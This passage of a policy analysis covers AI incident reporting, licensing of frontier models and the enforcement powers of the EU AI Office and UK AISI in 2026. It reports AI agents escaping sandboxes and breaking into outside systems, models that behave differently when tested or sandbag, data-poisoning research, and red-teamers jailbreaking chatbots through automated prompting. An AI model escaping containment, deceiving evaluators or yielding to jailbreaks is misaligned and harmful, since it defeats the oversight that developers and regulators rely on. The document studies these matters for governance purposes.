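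OpenAI had treated the website episode as a research finding about misalignment and the Hugging Face incident as a security breach. It argued that nobody had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* responds that OpenAI had signed one, the EU Code. Both have a point, because the Code does require reports but defines what must be reported by the harm done. An agent that takes over an obscure website may reveal a lot about a model while doing very little harm.

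### What the public sees, and who may speak up

California's incident reports are confidential and exempt from public records requests under state law. Developers and members of the public file them through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* portal. Officials may share the reports with legislators, the governor or federal agencies, though CalMatters (2025) notes that what companies call trade secrets may be removed first. The public will get a yearly summary that combines the incidents and names no company. New York plans a similar summary from 2028.

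There is good reason for secrecy, because a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat the escape. But there are so few frontier developers that people may not learn much from a summary vague enough to keep the company anonymous.

As of early December 2026, almost no official information about AI incidents was public. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's register, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists none as filed. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Public knowledge of the summer's incidents comes mainly from the companies, journalists, and investigators the companies let in. METR and Redwood, who investigated at OpenAI, agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and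 fixed the problem.

Employees can fill some of this gap if they can report problems safely. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing a "covered employee" who warns the authorities of a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that the warning contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

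The law's strong protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports critics' complaint that late amendments left out contractors and most staff. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed the agents' message board would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations and might not apply if the escape broke no law. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

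### Washington's early-warning channel

The federal government is building its own reporting channel. On 15 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, adopted its charter and began a 120-day review (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The review ends in mid-February 2027. Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, is responsible for the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and other problems.

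That list is much broader than California's, and nothing in it depends on an injury. The visa applications would be an obvious thing to report through such a channel, but under SB 53 they would count only if the model had also deceived Anthropic in a dangerous way. The channel lacks legal force, so a company that doesn't report an incident risks the administration's anger rather than a fine. The task force's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, but Stan writes that no new laws or rules came up at their first meeting. The channel builds on an accord that AI chief executives signed in September and that President Trump has called "morally binding".

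The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create a legal duty to report critical safety incidents. These include the theft of model weights and loss of control, whether or not it injures anyone, according to *frontier act section by section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. Reports would go to a new undersecretary in the Commerce Department.

### What aviation learned from near misses

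In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, exists to pass on such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew describe what went wrong, including their own mistakes. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, add reports to a public database and send alerts about urgent hazards. The system has received more than two million reports, including about 100,000 a year in recent years.

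People report because they gain something by it. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of the violation another way. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. Pilots are also more willing to report because NASA, which runs the scheme, cannot punish them. The FAA originally ran it but handed it to NASA because pilots were reluctant to confess to their own regulator.

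The scheme has known weaknesses. NASA does not verify most reports, and because filing is voluntary, nobody can use them to calculate how often a problem occurs. A rise in reports may mean that danger has increased or only that people are more willing to report it.

Collecting warnings also does no good unless someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then examined existing aviation data for the airport. It found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner had come within about a nautical mile of each other with less than 400 feet of vertical separation. In 85 of these, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The helicopter route had stayed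 open even though this data had been available for years.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Since June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which drive without a human, and advanced driver assistance, which a human must supervise. The original order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. A 2025 amendment extended this to five days and removed the requirement to report some less serious crashes involving driver assistance.

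The first release of data, covering roughly ten months, contained 392 crashes with driver assistance and 130 with automated driving. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392, but manufacturers learn of crashes in different ways. Teslas send data to the company automatically, while some rivals had to wait for a customer to complain. The order also doesn't require manufacturers to report the miles each fleet has driven, so readers can't tell from the counts whose cars are safer. AI incident reports will have the same problem, because the developer with the best monitoring will appear to have the most dangerous models.

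Regulators can punish a company for leaving out serious details far more easily when reporting is mandatory than when it is voluntary. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later paid the agency a $1.5 million penalty, and paid another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report.

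### How broad should the definition be?

A narrow definition keeps the number of reports small and the legal duty clear, but it can exclude serious incidents. California's law did not cover any of the intrusions disclosed in the summer of 2026, including the one that OpenAI called its most severe. OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also say California will need to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

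The usual objection to a broad definition is that it would produce too many reports. Agents do unrequested things all the time, and most are trivial, such as editing the wrong file. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day and one in 100,000 ends in a reportable near miss. The developer would file ten reports a day, or 3,650 a year, and ten such companies would together file fewer than NASA receives from aviation. If the rate is one in 1,000, each company would file 365,000 a year, more than an office of ordinary size could read. A company that wanted to hide an incident might then report it among the many others.

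So the wording has to distinguish an agent that edits the wrong file from one that gets out of its sandbox. New York's discarded text was meant to do this by requiring evidence of increased risk, which seems a better standard than injury. Regulators could make it more precise by listing events that always count, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed test, tampering with its logs or using credentials that nobody gave it. Such a list would have covered OpenAI's escapes in late May.

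There is a good case for two reporting channels. Developers would have to report serious incidents to a regulator by a short deadline, with penalties for failing to report, as with car crashes. They would report near misses confidentially to a body that cannot punish anyone, which would look for patterns and warn other developers. The EU Code already does a small part of this by saying that a report on a serious incident should include data on related near misses, but that data arrives only after the harm has happened.

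Aviation's practice of offering leniency in exchange for incident reports would need changing before it suited AI companies. NASA's scheme protects individual pilots who admit honest mistakes. If a developer reported that a model had escaped its test environment and then let the same test continue, that would be a deliberate choice, and the leniency offered for the first report shouldn't cover it.

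## What would it mean to license powerful AI?

A licence applies before anything has gone wrong, whereas incident reports arrive afterwards. This matters most when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is. A regulator that can only ban models it has shown to be dangerous can't keep a poorly tested one from going on sale, but a licence requirement keeps that model off the market until the developer produces enough evidence that it is safe. Licensing also narrows the information gap, since officials don't have to work out which company to ask.

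### Developer, training run, release or auditor

When Altman proposed licences to senators in 2023, he left open what exactly the government would license. There are four main candidates:

| Licence for | What the authority decides | Precedent | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Whether the company is competent, secure and able to pay for damage | Bank charters | A sound company can still build a dangerous model |
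| The training run | Whether the plan for a new model is acceptably safe | Construction permits for reactors | There is no finished model to test |
| The release | Whether a finished model is safe enough for its intended users | Drug approval | Employees may already be using the model |
| The auditor | Whether an assessor is competent and independent | Licences for accountants | The developer may be free to ignore the findings |

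Release licensing has a serious gap because it does not cover internal models, such as the OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. A developer licence could have covered that model, because the authority could attach conditions to how a company runs its internal tests.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Verma, Salha and colleagues deliberately accept this gap. Their proposed American agency would certify AI systems for deployment but would not regulate research and development, to avoid slowing innovation. Low-risk systems would face only transparency rules, and a board of experts would review the riskiest. Elsewhere in the proposal, though, the board evaluates every system before certification, which would overload it with trivial cases.

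California will start by certifying independent AI auditors and must have a full register of them running by 1 January 2029, according to de Boer in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

### A release licence, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. No democracy has a full licensing procedure for such a model, so this example borrows from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

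In its application, the developer identifies the exact version of the model, its intended users and its safeguards. It also states whether the model will run on the company's servers or be available to download. The authority first checks that the application is complete, which takes the FDA up to 60 days for a new drug.

**Evidence.** The developer submits its test results, including the bad ones, and a safety case. A government institute repeats the most important tests and adds some of its own. Drug approval divides the work similarly, with the company paying for the trials and the regulator examining the data.

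**Decision.** The authority approves the release, refuses it or asks for more work. The FDA usually sends an unsuccessful applicant a letter listing the problems, so that the company can fix them and reapply. The law also has to say what happens if the authority misses its deadline. Automatic approval would let dangerous models through whenever the office was short of staff, while automatic refusal would let officials block a model by doing nothing.

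The authority might attach conditions to a license, such as allowing only vetted security firms to use the model for the first two months or forbidding the developer from publishing the weights.

An AI model, unlike a drug's formula, keeps changing, so its licence has to state which changes need fresh approval. More training or access to new tools would probably need it, but a redesigned menu would not.

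Withdrawing a licence can be slow. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, on condition that the manufacturer run another trial. The trial showed no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw its approval until 2023. An AI regulator would need the power to suspend a model before holding a hearing.

### China's filing system

China comes closest to having a national release licence. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the requirement covers most public chatbots.

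The company sends its provincial regulator details of its training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test results. Officials can test the model themselves before the file goes to the national regulator. A technical standard published in 2024 sets the pass marks. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had listed 346 approved services.

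The first category of content that China forbids is anything that violates "core socialist values", so its system is largely a form of censorship. It doesn't apply to models that a company uses only internally. The James Madison Institute argues that China turned registration into licensing, and that an American government with the power to approve models could likewise extract concessions about what the models may output. That warning is fair for any release licence. However, Chinese developers can look up the pass marks, while American developers facing the White House's review cannot.

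### The American review of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he had postponed an earlier signing over concerns that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. The May draft let the government have a model for up to 90 days, and the final order cut this to 30, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

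The classified test for "covered" models measures hacking ability, but not whether a model can help with biological weapons or evade human control. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can ask whether a model is covered and help choose the "trusted partners". The 30-day period ends when those partners receive the model, so the public may wait longer.

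Some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", but under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only the powers that the section creates. Another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws, including export controls.

The unpublished framework met its 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters a great deal to UK AISI, whose work depends on early access to American models.

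### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls blocked foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled both, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Companies can't easily check the nationality of people using a public chatbot, so they may have to disable it for everyone to comply with a ban on foreign users.

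Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch but limited the release at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. Claims Journal writes that OpenAI also made significant changes at the government's request, and that both companies considered the government's actions excessive.

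This was licensing in effect. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The think tank can't show that this threat persuaded OpenAI, though the timing makes it plausible. The Foundation for American Innovation, which has very different politics, reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of OpenAI's limited launch.

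The procedure looked nothing like licensing, because neither company had a published standard to meet or a deadline for an answer from the government. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the Anthropic decision as the result of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but the agency's findings apparently had little effect.

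The legal basis was also narrow. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no plausible basis in statute. Export controls have a statutory basis, but they govern who may receive a technology, and Congress has exempted them from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review. OpenAI had complied with a request, so it had no order to challenge in court.

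The government showed it could stop a release in an emergency, which may sometimes be necessary. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Without such rules, other developers can't tell from the two cases what would get their own models approved.

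### Which models would need a licence?

A licensing law has to identify dangerous models, preferably before developers finish building them. Legislators have mostly relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because developers can estimate it in advance and more compute has usually meant more capability. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, while California and New York use a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶.

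The higher threshold looks much less useful now that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. Some of those models advanced the frontier.

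Kaplan's figure and the law seem to count the largest items in the same way. California includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's successes on practice tasks) or other material changes. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified that its figure also includes reinforcement learning, so leaving out that stage doesn't explain the mismatch.

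The two counts could still differ in borderline cases. California's definition doesn't mention the compute a developer spends on abandoned experiments, or on having a larger model write training data for a smaller one. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that leaving out discarded branches of development would let companies hide much of their work from regulators. The law also counts simple, low-precision operations the same as more demanding ones.

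Outsiders can't easily check the total. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter, or weight, and each token of training text. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, had guessed that one family of Claude models used about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens:

6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁶

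After Kaplan's disclosure, he lowered his guess to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens each, or 27 trillion tokens:

6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁵

The first guess puts the models over California's threshold and the second puts them under it.

Nesov also points out that Kaplan wrote "most", so Mythos and Fable may well exceed 10²⁶. Anthropic would still be a regulated developer if it had trained even one model above that threshold. But California requires a transparency report before release only for each model above the threshold, so Anthropic could release a capable Claude below it without one.

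With a lower threshold, a licensing office would spend much of its time on models well behind the frontier. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, compared with 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. They also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. This would capture a steadier number of models, but it would miss a small, efficient model that turned out to be dangerous.

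Compute works better as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it to decide which models to examine more closely, then evaluations to decide which safeguards they need. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing shared limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan likes pretraining loss as a research tool, but notes that it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, so a limit based on loss alone would miss much of what makes a model useful or dangerous. Licensing developers largely avoids this problem, because officials can identify the few companies at the frontier without predicting how capable each model will be.

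### What drugs and reactors show

In the best-known success of drug licensing, the FDA held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. A company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960. At the time, applications took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected, and a reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept objecting that the evidence was inadequate. The drug was still unapproved when doctors in Europe discovered the harm. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that new drugs worked.

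The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the tougher law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market, though other researchers attributed part of the fall to other causes. A standard review still takes about a year. But regulators can move faster when they have prepared. The FDA had followed the trials of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine for months, and authorised it three weeks after the company applied. An AI regulator that saw a model during training could also keep its final review short.

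Nuclear licensing is a harsher precedent. NuScale, an American reactor company, spent more than $500 million preparing one design for approval, and the review took about three and a half years, by which time most AI models would be obsolete. A licence also does not guarantee safety. The reactor that partly melted down at Three Mile Island in 1979 had received its operating licence about 14 months earlier.

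Both systems also rest on better science than AI regulators have. Engineers can calculate how a reactor will respond if a pump fails. A drug doesn't behave differently because it is in a trial, but some AI models can tell when they are being tested and may act differently as a result. For now, a regulator could reasonably license a model on narrower grounds, such as whether its safeguards withstand known attacks and whether thieves could steal its weights.

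### New entrants, delay and models from abroad

Licensing favours companies that can already afford lawyers and testing teams. The unpublished American framework may make this worse. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Publishing the rules, exempting small models and reducing fees for newcomers would help. The FDA, for example, can waive the fee for a small company's first drug application. Licensing can also help careful companies compete. When Anthropic endorsed California's law, it argued that without shared transparency rules, developers might cut back their safety programmes to keep up with rivals. The same argument applies to requiring every frontier developer to wait for approval.

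Free speech protections are a further obstacle to licensing in the United States. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that restricting the release of open models, or access to a model through its programming interface, would be a prior restraint (a government restriction imposed before speech takes place). American courts are deeply suspicious of such restrictions. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that a film licensing board had to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow prompt review by a judge. An AI licence with the same safeguards would have a better chance in court than an unexplained request from the White House.

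Delay also has drawbacks, since a new model may help defenders repair software or doctors find treatments. Only 12 days passed between GPT-5.6's limited launch and its reported approval, but a month's wait for every update would be much more disruptive. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American restrictions could slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which Claims Journal describes as a rival to more expensive American systems. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, complained that America was "tying itself in knots".

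A national licence has limited reach over foreign models. The United States could stop American cloud companies from hosting an unlicensed model and banks from using it, but it couldn't stop a criminal from running downloaded weights on private hardware. This weakens the case for holding back an American model whose abilities are already available elsewhere. When a model is clearly ahead, even a short delay gives trusted partners time to find and repair the flaws it could exploit. The authority should demand stronger evidence before approving a model whose developer plans to publish the weights, because it can't recall the copies.

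## Which national bodies already do this work, and what can they compel?

The European Union can order a model off its market, though no democracy has a full licensing system for frontier models. The British and American testing institutes can't order a model withdrawn, and they depend on developers agreeing to work with them.

| | EU AI Office | UK AISI | CAISI (now CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Research the gravest risks of frontier AI and advise the government | Test American and foreign models and give developers feedback |
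| Documents | Can demand them | Can ask for them | Can ask for them |
| Access to models | Can demand it, down to the weights | By agreement, often before release | By agreement, often before release |
| Corrections | Can require changes, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Can suggest fixes | Can suggest fixes |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | None |
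| Main results | Formal questions to more than 30 developers | More than 30 models tested, and repairs to safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic | Repairs to an OpenAI agent, and published tests of Chinese models |

### The AI Office's powers, in order

The AI Act gives its enforcement powers to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which uses them through the AI Office. The articles that matter most are *Article 91* on information, *Article 92* on evaluations, *Article 93* on corrective measures and *Article 101* on fines. The Commission publishes the current text of all four.

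The law firm WSGR wrote in August 2026 that the EU AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the EU AI Act.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. The request must state the legal basis, the purpose, a deadline and the possible fine. A company may answer through its lawyers, but it remains responsible if they get something wrong.

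If the documents aren't enough to settle the matter, the office can test the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from one of the most capable models. It would typically do this after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. In July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specified what that means. Officials may require access to the weights, to the servers that run the model, and to everything that the developer's own employees can reach. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the officials' activity, because a company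 could otherwise read the test questions in its logs and train the next version to pass them. The AI Office can compel such access, whereas METR received employee-like access at Anthropic because Anthropic offered it.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to run these tests. It has to consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), there are few qualified independent evaluators. Those with the most experience have often gained it by working with developers.

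Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a developer to meet its basic duties, such as documenting the model. It can tell a developer to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. All of these are worded as requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined. A developer can also avoid a request by offering commitments, which the Commission may then make binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

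All this could take months, so the July regulation adds a faster route. In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including temporarily keeping a model off the market, if it finds at first sight that the developer has broken the Act. None of the four articles mentions interim orders, so a developer that received one would probably ask a court whether the Commission could create that power in a procedural regulation.

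### How large the fines can be

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two figures meet at a turnover of €500 million:

0.03 × €500 million = €15 million

A company with €100 million in turnover could face a fine of 15% of its turnover, while one with €500 million or more faces at most 3%. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

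The same maximum fine applies to breaking the Act's rules, refusing information or giving false or incomplete answers, denying access to a model, and ignoring a corrective measure. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but the official text contains no lower tier. This gives the office leverage early in a case, because a company can be fined as much for a misleading letter as for a dangerous model.

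Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It generally has five years from the conduct to act, though each formal step restarts this period, up to a total of ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission's record with social media companies suggests that fines will come slowly. Its powers over the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act took effect in August 2023. It opened a case against X that December and issued its first fine, €120 million against X, two years later. A frontier developer might release several generations of models in that time.

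### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after gaining its powers. Sources give dates between 24 August and 1 September because they describe different events. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent the letters on 24 August. On 26 August Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) gives 29 August, the date she confirmed the letters. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported on them on 1 September.

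GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* puts the number of recipients at more than 30. According to Euractiv, that many companies received questions about copyright, while a smaller group of leading developers received questions about safety. Virkkunen asked these developers how they stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release.

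Mätzler says the letters were titled "Simple request for information", the phrase EU competition officials use for the milder of their two kinds of request. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first recipients. Huxiu lists both, but Virkkunen named no companies and said that some developers had not received a letter because they were already in close contact with the office. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, also relays a report that the letters went mainly to companies outside that informal dialogue.

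The Commission's warnings grew stronger as more agent incidents came to light. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to get their house in order and said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 14 October 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over break-ins by their agents. According to Constantin's summary of the story, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

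In November, the Commission asked both companies more questions, according to a report relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

By late November the Commission had announced no Article 92 evaluation, corrective measure or fine. Cornelißen writes that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. The new powers may have had little to do with that access, since Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos before those powers took effect.

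In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several European campaign groups call for the office to follow unsatisfactory answers with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing use and test results. The office could check such claims through evaluations, though not through a questionnaire, but the unit responsible for evaluations had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

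The office can also learn about problems from outside the companies. Mätzler reports that it has opened a channel for whistleblowers. Businesses that build products on someone else's model can complain about the developer through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). For instance, a software company has a commercial reason to complain if the developer withholds documentation.

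### Does the Act reach a model that was never released?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can act on the summer's break-ins. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as quoted in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. According to Huxiu, a company becomes a "provider" only by placing a model on the market, and the duties to test, document and report depend on that status. On that reading, the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack falls outside the Act because OpenAI used it only internally.

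The Act's preamble suggests a narrower exemption. *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024) quotes Recital 97, which exempts models that a company uses before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. If OpenAI's staff had also used the model for ordinary work, it wouldn't qualify. But recitals only help judges interpret the articles and can't override them.

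Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce dangers that may arise from a model's development, sale or use. Legislators would hardly have mentioned development if everything before the sale were exempt. OpenAI could reply that the article covers only models that eventually reach the market, and the definition supports this.

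The Commission has a clearer right to ask questions than to punish the break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, so they are providers whatever the status of their research models. The Commission can learn a lot about whether their products are safe from how they contain and monitor experimental agents, and Article 91 covers any information it needs to assess compliance.

A fine for the Hugging Face attack itself would be harder to defend. OpenAI could cite the exemption and also point out that the attack happened in July, before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. Neither objection would apply to a fine for a false answer to a formal request sent in October. Recalling a model that was never on sale would be pointless, but the Commission could still act against a released model with the same fault.

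### UK AISI: testing by agreement

The UK institute gets its access through agreements with developers. Beaumont writes that the British government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, each including a commitment to work with the institute. A research partnership with Google DeepMind, announced in November 2025, adds shared data and joint publications. By July 2026 the institute had access agreements with all the major frontier developers, according to DSIT (2026), the annual report of its parent department. The memoranda record what both sides intend to do, so the government couldn't sue a developer that stopped sending models.

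Once the institute has a model, its staff try to make it give harmful answers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of them asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, so they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of equipment and step-by-step instructions. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The team shares its findings with the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

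OpenAI gave a fairly detailed account of such repairs in September 2025. The institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. In response, OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its policies, and further trained the classifiers that screen conversations. Anthropic wrote the same month that one universal jailbreak, a trick that works on many kinds of forbidden request, had led it to restructure its safeguards rather than just block that trick.

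Safeguards have also become harder to break. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second. The institute doesn't deserve all the credit, because developers also use their own testers and other outside testers. According to The Star, the institute has nevertheless found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

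The institute also studies problems that no single developer has much reason to investigate. Beaumont's examples include a benchmark for early signs that a model could copy itself, and methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. With Anthropic, the institute ran what he calls the largest study to date of data poisoning, in which an attacker hides harmful examples in a model's training data. The study found that even a tiny amount of poisoned data can affect the finished model.

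In April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. The Star reports that the institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and that security experts cited them widely. The EU's compulsory powers were still almost four months from taking effect.

But the institute's researchers don't receive information about how the leading models are trained, and they share much of their work only with certain companies and government agencies. So the public often can't tell whether a developer fixed a fault, or how long the fix took.

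The institute still has no legal basis of its own. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised a law that would make the voluntary agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. DSIT's July 2026 annual report covers the department's legislation on data, online safety and cybersecurity but doesn't mention such a bill.

### CAISI: similar tests, less influence

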